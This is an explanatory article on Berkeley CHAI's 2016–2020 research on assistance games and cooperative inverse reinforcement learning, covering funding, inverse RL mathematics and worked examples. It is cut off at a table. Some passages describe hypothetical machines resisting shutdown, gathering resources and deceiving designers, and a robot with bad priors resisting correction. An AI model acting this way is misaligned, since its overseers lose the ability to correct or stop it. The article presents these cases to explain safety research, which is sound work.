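# The Center for Human-Compatible AI's research on assistance games, 2016–2020

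## The Berkeley center and the ideas it started from

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, that works on keeping AI systems under human control as their abilities approach and pass those of people. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, launched it in August 2016. Its best-known work is on assistance games, in which a human and a machine share a payoff determined by the human's goals, which the machine does not know at the start. Russell and three Berkeley colleagues gave the first formal definition in 2016, under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The idea grew out of earlier research on inferring goals from behavior, which Russell had brought into AI in 1998.

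### People and money

In spring 2016, Russell and the Berkeley roboticist Anca Dragan taught a graduate course called Human-Compatible AI. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) lists it as the first of three such courses. When the center opened that August, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) named seven co-investigators and collaborators: Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley; Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell; and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Griffiths, a psychologist, was the only one from outside computer science.

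Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that counted advanced AI among the global catastrophic risks it worked on. It recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year, so the grant covered only part of the plan. His other funding was roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. He had already committed most of this or soon would, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a center without substantial new money. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for that decision.

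Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly to build the field. It expected a center to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps to build careers on it, and it hoped that a well-funded group at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning. By its own account, it had little evidence for this beyond an impression, from an investigation still in progress, that new academic centers are a common part of successful attempts to build fields. The case also relied heavily on one man, because Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who seemed more focused on the risks that concerned it. Berkeley staff reviewed the grant write-up before it was published. Open Philanthropy was more guarded in its forecast, giving a 50% chance that the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year after two years and have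 a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisors.

By September 2020, according to Russell, the center had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, 5 staff and around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, roughly 25 of them PhD students. It also had branches at Michigan and Cornell. Gifts from organizations and individuals still provided most of its funding.

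Other organizations were also working on the safety of advanced AI in these years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit also based in Berkeley, pursued agent foundations, its name for mathematical research on what it means for an idealized agent to reason and pursue goals. OpenAI, which opened in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, built AI systems and had a safety team. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, did the same on a larger scale. Some people worked with more than one of these groups. Russell sat on MIRI's advisory board, and according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, the mathematician Andrew Critch took leave from MIRI to help launch CHAI and became its first research scientist in March 2018.

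### A robot in an apartment

Readers of CHAI's papers need to know a few technical terms, which a household robot can illustrate. Suppose the robot shares an apartment with one person, Ines, who likes a hot drink before work. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is. For Ines, it might give 2 to a morning with coffee, 1 to one with tea and 0 to one with neither. Multiplying every number by ten or adding three to each doesn't change the best course of action, because only the comparisons between the numbers matter.

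Making a drink takes several steps, so the robot also needs a model of how one step leads to the next. The usual choice is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write an MDP as a list of five things, ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states: where the robot stands, whether the kettle is on, whether there is a clean mug.
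- A is the set of actions.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A robot that reaches for a mug might grasp it nine times in ten and knock it over the tenth.
- R is the reward function.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a coffee worth 2 that arrives three steps from now counts for 2 × 0.9³, about 1.46.

A policy, written π, picks an action in every state. Its value from a starting state s₀ is the discounted reward that it brings in on average:

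V^π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest value, and reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding it from experience.

In a real apartment, the robot cannot see everything, such as whether the milk in a closed carton has gone sour. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state and keeps probabilities over what it might be. The robot might start with an 80% probability that the milk is fresh, then open the carton and revise it. Opening the carton uses up a step and makes no coffee, but it can still be the best action because of what the robot learns.

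The unobserved part of the state can include a person's goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) credits Fern and colleagues with a 2014 model of this kind, in which the machine helps the person while still working out the goal. In the apartment, the robot would keep probabilities for "Ines prefers coffee" and "Ines prefers tea", just as it does for the milk. Much of CHAI's mathematics starts from treating the goal as hidden in this way.

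### Reading goals off behavior

A designer still has to write down the rewards, or at least a set of candidates. Abbeel and Ng pointed out in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that this is hard for a task such as driving, because the designer must state exactly how to trade one desirable thing against another. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behavior. Control theory already had a version of this idea, which *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces to Kalman's 1964 work on the inverse problem of optimal control.

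*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates Russell's 1998 formulation of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the task of determining the reward function an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behavior in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its environment. Arora and Doshi note that Russell suggested IRL as a source of computational models of human and animal behavior. He also argued that a reward function carries over to new settings better than a policy does. If Ines moves her kettle, for example, a robot that has copied her movements can't adapt, but one that has learned she wants coffee can make a new plan.

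Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell supplied the first algorithms, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and ran straight into the problem that has shaped the field since. Number the actions so that the one the expert takes in each state is action 1. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) sets out, the expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

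(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, and P₁ and Pₐ are the tables of transition probabilities under the two actions. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state if the expert carries on as before. The inequality means that taking action a for one step never leads, on average, to states of higher value. An R of all zeros satisfies it, whatever the expert does. Many plausible reward functions also satisfy it. Ines's morning routine, for example, fits a love of coffee, of warm kitchens, or of the sound of the grinder.

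Ng and Russell used rules of thumb to choose among the candidate rewards. They preferred rewards that made the expert's action beat the next-best one by as much as possible and, among those, small rewards, which tend to leave most states at zero. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, then finds the answer efficiently. But the observations don't favor this answer over the other candidates, so it may not be the true reward.

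Later researchers dealt with the ambiguity in different ways. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and looked for a policy whose average feature totals match the expert's. This can produce good driving without recovering the driver's true reward, so it is better suited to imitation than to learning what the driver cares about. IRL also worked on hard physical tasks. Arora and Doshi describe a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced maneuvers after IRL had extracted an expert operator's preferences over 24 features.

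Ramachandran and Amir's method assigns a probability to every candidate reward function instead of choosing one, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule with each action it observes. In their example, an expert keeps circling through three of the four states in a small world, and a high reward at any one of the three would explain the circling. CHAI carried this approach of keeping the full distribution into its own models.

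### Choosing well most of the time

To update on an action, the learner must know how likely the action would be under each candidate. If people always chose the best option, a single odd choice would rule a candidate out for good. Ng and Russell had already flagged imperfect behavior as an important problem for later work. The answer that took hold is to treat people as Boltzmann-rational, choosing better options more often than worse ones, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

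P(a) = e^(βR(a)) / Σ_b e^(βR(b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options b, so the probabilities add up to one. When a choice has later consequences, the action's long-run value replaces its immediate reward. The coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choice is random, and as β grows it approaches perfect optimization.

Ines's rewards are the same as before (coffee 2, tea 1, neither 0), and the robot starts with even odds between these and the same numbers with coffee and tea swapped. The table shows her choices at three levels of β, and how sure the robot becomes that she prefers coffee after seeing her make it once.

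| β | Makes coffee | Makes tea | Makes neither | Robot's probability that she prefers coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 99.3% |

The last column shows why the setting of β matters so much. If Ines prefers tea and her β is 1, she will still make coffee on about one morning in four. A robot that assumes β = 5 and starts watching on such a morning becomes 99.3% sure of the wrong preference, while a robot with the right β would be only 73% sure. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found, by theory and experiment, that overestimating β is especially harmful to reward inference. Only the product of β and the reward enters the formula, so a robot cannot tell from choices alone whether a person has strong preferences or has mild preferences and chooses carefully.

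Two papers from 2020 derive the exponential formula from different assumptions. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues start from Luce's choice axiom in mathematical psychology, under which an option's probability is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. They get the formula by making desirability an exponential function of reward. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan suppose only that a person's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ε. They then choose the distribution of choices with maximum entropy, which is the one that adds no further assumptions. The result is the Boltzmann formula, with β falling as ε grows. In the table, Ines at β = 1 averages about 1.58 out of a possible 2, so her ε is about 0.42.

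This is a reasonable argument for a default, but it does not show that people behave this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to an alternative from marketing research, random-utility models, in which people choose the option with the highest value after random noise has shifted the values. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) nonetheless still treats the Boltzmann formula as the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a reward function to people's comparisons of a model's outputs.

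### What watching leaves out

By 2016, a robot could watch a fallible person and assign sensible probabilities to what she might want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open their paper with two objections to having the robot observe Ines, learn her reward function and act on it. The first is that a robot that adopts her reward function as its own will try to get coffee for itself instead of for Ines. The designer can easily prevent this by setting the robot's objective as reward for Ines. Learning about her then makes the robot better at pursuing that objective without changing it.

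The other, deeper objection is that classical IRL assumes the person acts as if no robot were there, doing the task as efficiently as she can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this assumption demonstration by expert. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot. Ines would teach it more by opening the cupboard with the spare beans, even though she needs none today, and by explaining what to do when someone leaves the pot on the hot plate. The robot would learn more by asking about the steam button than by only watching. A robot that assumes Ines is an efficient expert will misread the detour to the cupboard, perhaps as a sign that she values the cupboard itself. Boltzmann-rationality does not help much, since it treats the detour as a slip when Ines meant it as instruction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues class the noisy models of Ramachandran and Amir and of Ziebart and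 colleagues as variations on the same assumption.

Parts of a remedy existed before CHAI. Arora and Doshi describe an IRL method in which the learner asks the expert for demonstrations in the states where it is least certain. In 2012, Cakmak and Lopes had a teacher choose the starting points from which an expert's demonstrations would be most informative. In the hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues, the machine already acted to help, but the person was part of the environment and so had no reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a player, who can give up some reward now to show the robot something that benefits both of them later.

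## Alignment as uncertainty about what people want

In an assistance game, the robot does not know at the start what it should optimize and has to learn this from a person. Most AI research before 2016 assumed instead that a designer states the objective in full and the machine pursues it. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) calls this the standard model and argues that it is a mistake. The book, written for general readers, is his fullest account of what should replace it.

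### What is wrong with a fixed objective

People are usually considered intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives, and AI researchers applied this definition to machines. Russell thinks this was a mistake because people have their own objectives, while machines have only those that someone gives them. A machine can therefore count as highly intelligent while pursuing something that nobody wants. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) says that control theory, where engineers minimize a cost function, also relies on objectives supplied from outside, as do operations research, statistics and economics.

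One of Stuart Russell's examples is a domestic robot looking after hungry children whose parent is working late. The refrigerator is empty, and the robot might cook the family's cat because it can assess the cat's nutritional value but doesn't know the family is attached to it. To prevent this, a designer would have had to think in advance of cats and many other things people care about.

Russell argues that mistakes of this kind have been manageable because machines could do little harm before someone switched them off and corrected the objective. A more capable machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent that, since it achieves less when it is off. It also has a reason to gather resources, and even to deceive its designers about the objective until it has had time to achieve it. Good planning alone can lead a machine to do these things, without malice or consciousness.

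Russell's main present-day example is social media. An algorithm that maximizes clicks can show people what they like, but it can get more clicks by making them more predictable. In *Human Compatible*, Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a chapter he published later, he says only that the effect may be contributing to polarization and extremism. The later claim is easier to defend, because showing that an algorithm would gain from changing its users does not show how much any algorithm has changed them.

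The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that working out what people mean is part of intelligence, so a machine clever enough to be dangerous would not make such crude mistakes. Russell replies that nothing in the standard model makes a machine pursue goals that nobody gave it. The robot in the kitchen might accurately predict that the children will cry, but this won't affect what it does unless their crying counts in its objective.

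### The three principles

Russell proposes three principles to guide researchers and developers in building machines differently. They are not laws for the machines to follow.

1. The machine's only aim is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of evidence about them.

A machine with this aim places no value on its own survival, though it might still avoid damage because its owner would have to pay for repairs. Uncertainty gives it a reason to ask permission, accept correction and, according to a result CHAI published in 2017, let people switch it off. Tying preferences to behavior gives the word "preference" a definite meaning. Russell says it is probably meaningless to say that a preference exists if it would never affect any real or hypothetical choice. He counts many things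 as behavior, including commands, requests, inaction, the books people write and the way they arrange their houses.

Russell also uses the word "preferences" broadly. If you watched two films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead, you could say which you prefer, or that you are indifferent. *If We Succeed* formally describes preferences as rankings of lotteries over complete futures, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Preferences therefore include concern for other people and for animals as well as a taste in pizza. Russell avoids the word "values" because readers tend to take it to mean moral values and ask whose values he plans to install. He would install none. The machine would learn a separate model of each person's preferences, without copying the behavior it learned from. If it watched an official taking bribes to pay for his children's schooling,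 it should learn that he badly wants them educated, and look for a way to help without harming anyone else.

The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020), by Russell and Peter Norvig, brought the argument to students. The first edition, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" that reached no firm conclusion. Russell says in CHAI's 2020 progress report that the fourth edition describes the risks of the standard model at length, sets out the principles of the new model, and includes most of the technical material from the center's papers.

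### When uncertainty changes the choice

Uncertainty about the objective is not generally enough to make a machine cautious. For example, suppose a robot assigns a 60% probability to Ines wanting coffee this morning and 40% to her wanting tea. The drink she wants is worth 2 to her and the other is worth 0, while cocoa is worth 1.3 in both cases.

| Action | Worth if she wants coffee (60%) | Worth if she wants tea (40%) | Average |
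|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Make tea | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Make cocoa | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

A risk-neutral robot that is uncertain which drink a person wants chooses the one with the highest average value, which is cocoa. A second robot has no uncertainty. Its designer has told it that coffee is worth 1.2, tea 0.8 and cocoa 1.3, so it also makes cocoa. If the probability that the person wants coffee rises to 80% and the designer updates the second robot's numbers to match, both robots switch to coffee. An observer could not tell from their choices which robot was uncertain.

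The same is true of long plans. If the robot gives probability pᵢ to each candidate reward function Rᵢ, the average reward is

R̄(s, a) = Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ(s, a)

A policy's value is a discounted sum of rewards, so averaging its value over the candidate reward functions gives its value under their average, R̄. The best policy for the uncertain robot is therefore the best policy for a robot that is certain of R̄. Russell accepts this in both *If We Succeed* and the later chapter. So a machine can be very unsure what people want and still behave just like one built on the standard model.

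The equivalence covers only robots that go by averages. A robot that guarded against the worst case would stay with cocoa even at 80%, because coffee might be worth nothing. Averaging also requires putting the candidates on a common scale. Multiplying all the numbers in the tea column by ten would not change what a tea drinker likes best, but it would make tea the robot's best choice. The robot cannot tell which scale is right from her choice of drink alone, for the same reason that it cannot tell strong preferences from careful choosing.

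Next, the robot gets the option of asking Ines what she wants, with 0.2 subtracted for disturbing her. If she answers truthfully, it makes the right drink every time and averages 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, which is better than making cocoa without asking. The second robot can also ask, but it will rate cocoa highest whatever Ines says, so asking would only reduce its total to 1.1. It would also make cocoa if she called out that she wanted tea.

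In general, a robot that sees some evidence o before acting can expect

Σₒ P(o) maxₐ E[R(a) | o] ≥ maxₐ E[R(a)]

The robot chooses after seeing the evidence on the left side and without seeing it on the right. If the same action is best whatever the evidence is, the two sides are equal and asking has no value. In the example, the difference is 2 − 1.3 = 0.7, so the robot should ask as long as asking reduces the expected value by less than 0.7.

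The robot should stop asking once it is more than 90% sure that Ines wants coffee, because making coffee then averages over 1.8, which is better than asking. With the original odds, it also does better not to ask if Ines is half asleep and names the right drink less than three times in four. A robot that consults people because it is uncertain will therefore consult them less as it grows more confident, whether or not the confidence is justified.

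Instead of asking, the robot could watch which cupboard she opens, if that were equally informative. Russell therefore describes the main difference between the two models as the flow of preference information from people to machines while the machines are running.

### How much more general the new model is

In the progress report, Russell calls the new model "strictly more general" than the standard one. This is true only if every standard problem is a case of the new model and the new model also covers problems that the standard one cannot.

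If the robot assigns one reward function a probability of 1, it has nothing to learn and optimizes that function. *If We Succeed* calls the standard model an "extreme special case" for this reason. The standard model is right when someone can state every relevant objective completely and correctly within the machine's scope of action, as in chess.

The new model is strictly more general than the way AI researchers usually set up their problems, but not more general than everything their mathematics could already express. It goes beyond an MDP with a known reward over states that the robot can observe, since no such reward for the three drinks would lead the second robot to ask for the same reason as the first. But the hidden-goal POMDP of Fern and colleagues already allows a robot to ask for that reason, because "2 for the drink she wants, 0 for the other" is a fixed and fully known rule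 even while her taste is hidden. As long as her way of acting is also fixed, the robot faces an ordinary POMDP. Russell's first principle is also a fixed objective, stated in terms of something the machine cannot see.

The more general model requires the designer to specify more. Instead of the single reward function used in the standard model, she supplies a set of candidate reward functions, a starting probability for each, and an account of how people's behavior depends on what they want. She can get any of these wrong. Russell wants researchers to rebuild search, game playing, planning and reinforcement learning without assuming a known objective. In each area, they would have to decide how to represent the machine's initial uncertainty and how the machine will get information about people's preferences.

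### What "provably beneficial" promises

CHAI describes its aim as provably beneficial AI. In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls the phrase "an aspiration rather than a promise" and sketches the sort of theorem he has in mind. Given a machine's components, how they connect to each other and to the world, and how they learn, it would be a proof that, with very high probability, the machine's behavior comes very close in value to the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could manage. The result would have to hold however capable the components became.

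Even this ideal theorem would not guarantee perfect behavior, which is unattainable in a game like Go, let alone in the world. It also could not rule out bad luck. For example, a machine that sees a roulette ball land on zero forty times in a row may reasonably but wrongly conclude that someone has rigged the table. In 2019 Russell thought researchers were a long way from proving any such theorem for really intelligent machines in the real world.

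A proof also holds only when its assumptions do. Engineers calculate with perfectly rigid beams, which do not exist, but good engineers know when the error matters. Attackers have listened to keyboards to defeat protocols that cryptographers had proved secure. Russell sees a similar gap in AI, where a proof that a program cannot rewrite its own code might not account for the program persuading a person to do it. Much of the theory in his book assumes a rational human, which he thinks is probably a worse approximation than the rigid beam.

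The theorems CHAI had by 2022 were more modest. *If We Succeed* lists one showing that a robot that solves an assistance game leaves the human no worse off, on average, than she would be without it. This requires assumptions about the robot's starting probabilities, including which reward functions they treat as possible. A robot whose only candidates are "coffee" and "tea" cannot learn that Ines is fasting before a blood test. The progress report therefore says that machines of the new kind are provably beneficial "under some conditions," and notes that a robot with bad starting probabilities can become certain of the wrong preferences and resist shutdown.

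### Are preferences the right target?

In all of these theorems, benefit means satisfying preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that this is the wrong aim. If they are right, even a flawless proof would be of little use. The criticism comes partly from inside, since Carroll was at Berkeley and had co-written a 2019 paper that CHAI lists among its own.

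They start by noting that a preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason. People construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as health or honesty. Ines may choose coffee because she likes the taste or because she has a long drive ahead. The ranking is the same, but decaf would suit her only in the first case. Russell could correctly answer that a ranking of complete futures already covers what she would want in both cases, but nobody can write such a ranking down, and a robot has to guess it from a few choices. Knowing her reasons would help it guess. So far, this is an objection more to how machines learn about people than to what machines should aim for.

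Incomplete preferences are harder to accommodate. Russell's viewer, shown films of two lives, either prefers one or is indifferent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may consider neither option better, but not consider them equal either. If she were merely indifferent, adding a hundred dollars to one option would decide the matter for her, but it probably wouldn't. A reward function cannot represent this because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people.

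Some decision theorists reply that the gaps are irrational, because a person who has them could accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off than when she started. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following Thornley, answer that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down.

They also object that expected utility theory explains how to satisfy preferences but not which ones should be satisfied. People adapt their wishes to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and an angry person may want to see someone hurt. Russell allows that machines may have to treat people differently if they actively prefer others' suffering. This exception is sensible, but it is hard to see how one person's preferences alone could justify it.

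Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align a machine with the standards of its role instead of with preferences. The people it affects would negotiate those standards. For a general assistant, they would include leaving hard choices to the person and refusing to harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one good against another, such as buying groceries, and making Ines a drink is surely such a task.

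They think reinforcement learning from human feedback already works more like this than its name suggests, because the people comparing outputs are usually judging how well a response meets a standard such as helpfulness, rather than what they want for themselves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this reading and adds that the training signal is fixed once the data are collected, while users and the world keep changing. By Russell's test, such a system is still close to the standard model because, although its objective came from people, nothing they do while it is running revises that objective.

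Russell has answered a related objection about plural and incommensurate values across cultures. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says that the problem is "far from impossible to handle" and gives the example of a simple AI that maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities. Adding up utilities can account for disagreement between people, but it requires a utility for each person, and the woman deciding whether to emigrate may not have one. In *Human Compatible*, Russell admits that stable preferences are an idealization. He also says that without certain assumptions, including that people have roughly coherent preferences, "we might as well go home." Zhi-Xuan and colleagues plainly disagree, since they propose a way to proceed without assuming coherent preferences.

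This criticism weakens the case for preferences more than the case for uncertainty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a good assistant does not presume to know what a person wants, and cite CHAI's 2016 paper for it. The numbers in the drinks table could instead measure how closely each action meets the standard for a good assistant, and the robot would still do better by asking. In the emigration case, however, the robot has no numbers to average, and asking the woman which option she prefers will not produce any. It can still help her learn more about both countries and leave the decision to her.

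## The assistance game and how it is solved

In the drinks example, the robot asked a question and Ines answered it. Often she will have to convey her answer through her actions instead, and some actions are more informative than others. An assistance game treats her as a second player with her own policy, so solving the game means working out how both she and the robot should act.

### Two players with one payoff

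Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game by a list much like the one for an MDP, with a second set of actions and a hidden parameter in the reward:

M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of world states, which both players see.
- A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) is the probability of the next state, given what both of them do.
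- Θ is the set of possible values of the reward parameter θ. Only the human sees θ, and it never changes during the game.
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward, and both players receive the same number.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability of each starting state and value of θ. Both players know it.
- γ is the discount.

In the apartment, θ might be "coffee" or "tea". The game begins by drawing θ at random from P₀. Ines then knows θ, while the robot knows only P₀. At every step, both players see the current state, choose their actions and then see each other's actions. The robot's policy can depend on the states and actions so far but not on the rewards, which would soon reveal θ.

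A solution is a pair of policies, (π^H, π^R). The optimal pair has the highest expected discounted reward, averaged over the starting states and the values of θ. Although the definition doesn't mention teaching or learning, Ines has a reason to teach because a better-informed robot gets her more reward, and the robot has a reason to learn because it shares her reward. Economists study a similar relationship between employers and employees, but employees have desires of their own. In a CIRL game, the robot can work against Ines only because it doesn't know θ.

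### Why the robot's belief is enough

When two players share a payoff but see different things, computer scientists call the problem a decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. General algorithms for these problems take time doubly exponential in the problem's size, because each player has to allow for everything the other might have seen and how the other will act on it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid most of this with a construction that Nayyar and colleagues published in 2013. It adds an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives Ines a decision rule that lists what to do for each possible θ, such as "reach for the grinder if you want coffee and the kettle if you want tea." Ines looks up her own case and acts, and the coordinator watches what she does.

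The coordinator is a single decision-maker facing an ordinary POMDP. Its hidden state is a pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| possible hidden states. The pair is enough because the only private information in a CIRL game is θ, which Ines learns at the start. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each player's private observations, which accumulate as the game goes on.

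This also explains why the robot can act on its belief about θ and forget how it arrived there. In any POMDP, the past matters only through the probabilities it leaves for the hidden state. Here the world state is visible, so only θ is uncertain, and the robot has seen exactly what the coordinator has. Writing b(θ) for the robot's probability of θ, its belief after the human takes action a^H is

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π^H(a^H | s, b, θ)

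Suppose the robot starts with a 60% probability that Ines wants coffee. If she follows the rule above and reaches for the kettle, the robot becomes certain that she wants tea. If she would reach for a mug whichever drink she wanted, seeing her do so leaves the probability at 60%. Ines has seen the same events as the robot, so she can work out its belief and choose her actions partly for their effect on it. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's policy depends only on the current state and its belief, and Ines's depends only on those and θ.

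### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how this affects human behavior with a small game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. θ lies between 0 and 1, and the robot initially considers all values equally likely. The human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, and the game ends.

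The robot gets no further information once its turn comes, so it should act on its average estimate of θ. Fifty paperclips and fifty staples are together worth 50 whatever θ is, while ninety staples are worth 90(1 − θ) and ninety paperclips are worth 90θ. The robot should therefore make ninety staples if its estimate is below 4/9, ninety paperclips if it is above 5/9, and fifty of each if it is in between.

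If the human were alone, two staples would be worth 2(1 − θ) to her, two paperclips 2θ, and one of each 1. One of each is never better than the best of the other two options, and ties with them only at θ = 0.5. A robot that expects her to choose as if she were alone will infer from two staples that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it will conclude that θ is exactly 0.5 and make 50 of each. She can predict these responses, so she should compare the total value of what she and the robot would make under each option.

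| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

The mixed pair is best when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554, because 51 is then at least as large as both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ. At θ = 0.49, for example, two staples are worth 1.02 to her, so she gives up 0.02 by making one of each, but the robot then makes a batch worth 50 instead of 90 staples worth 45.9.

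Once she acts this way, the robot should no longer treat her choice of one of each as proof that θ is exactly 0.5. But its average estimate is still 0.5, so it still makes 50 of each. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, and this pair of policies is the optimal solution of the game. Classical IRL is the robot's best reply to a human who acts as if she were alone, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting this way may not be her best reply to that robot.

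The theorem is only that games like this exist, and in this one the possible gain is small. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total from 69 to about 69.27. Even a robot that knew θ from the start would raise it only to 69.28.

### Teaching on a grid

For larger problems Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed an approximation. They assumed that reward is a weighted sum of features, with θ giving the weights, and had the human choose the demonstration path τ that maximizes

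φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

φ(τ) gives the path's feature totals, and φ_θ gives the totals the robot would expect from someone with reward parameter θ. The first term is the reward she collects along the path. The second penalizes paths that would mislead the robot about θ, and η sets the balance between the two.

They tested this rule in a simulated navigation task. In the first half of each game, the human steered a robot around a grid. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and moved on its own. It estimated θ using maximum-entropy IRL, a standard algorithm that allows for noisy demonstrations. A program played the human, either taking the most rewarding path or following the teaching rule. They ran both versions on the same 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features.

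The main measure was regret, the reward that the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ. The teaching rule gave significantly lower regret than expert demonstration and did better on two measures of how close the estimate came to the true θ (F > 962 and p < .0001 for all three). In one example, the expert went straight to the area of highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond the location of that area. The teacher visited both high-reward areas on the map.

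A follow-up experiment varied how optimal the robot expected the human to be, which corresponds to β in the Boltzmann formula. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfection, it predicts the same path for many different reward functions, so the teacher cannot help it distinguish between them. These results show how much can be gained when the teacher knows exactly which algorithm the learner runs, as the simulated teacher did.

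### What an exact solution costs

The coordinator's POMDP has few hidden states but a great many actions. Each action pairs a robot action with a rule that specifies what the human does for each possible goal, so there are |A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R| of them. Exact POMDP methods scale badly with the number of actions, and this number grows exponentially with the number of goals the human might have.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the solver need not search through the decision rules. Value iteration, the standard exact method, works backward from the end of the game. It builds conditional plans for the robot, each made up of an action a^R to take now and a further plan v(a^H) for each possible human response a^H. For each plan σ it stores α_σ(s), the value of following the plan from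 state s, where s now includes θ. The Bellman update computes these values from those already stored for later in the game.

By the time the solver considers a plan, it already knows how the robot would respond to each human action. The human knows θ, so the solver can work out what each action is worth to her:

Q_H(s, a^H, σ) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) α_v(a^H)(s′)

A rational human picks the action with the highest Q_H, and the solver can discard the rest:

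α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max_a^H Q_H(s, a^H, σ)

This leaves only the robot's own |A^R| actions to search. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal and that each step of value iteration takes a factor of |A^H|^|Θ| less time and memory.

They tested it on a cooking game in which a human and a robot prepare a meal together. In every round, each player adds one unit of an ingredient or nothing, so with two ingredients each has three possible actions. Only the human knows the recipe, and both get a reward of 1 if they make it.

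| Possible recipes | Actions in the coordinator's POMDP | Standard value iteration | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
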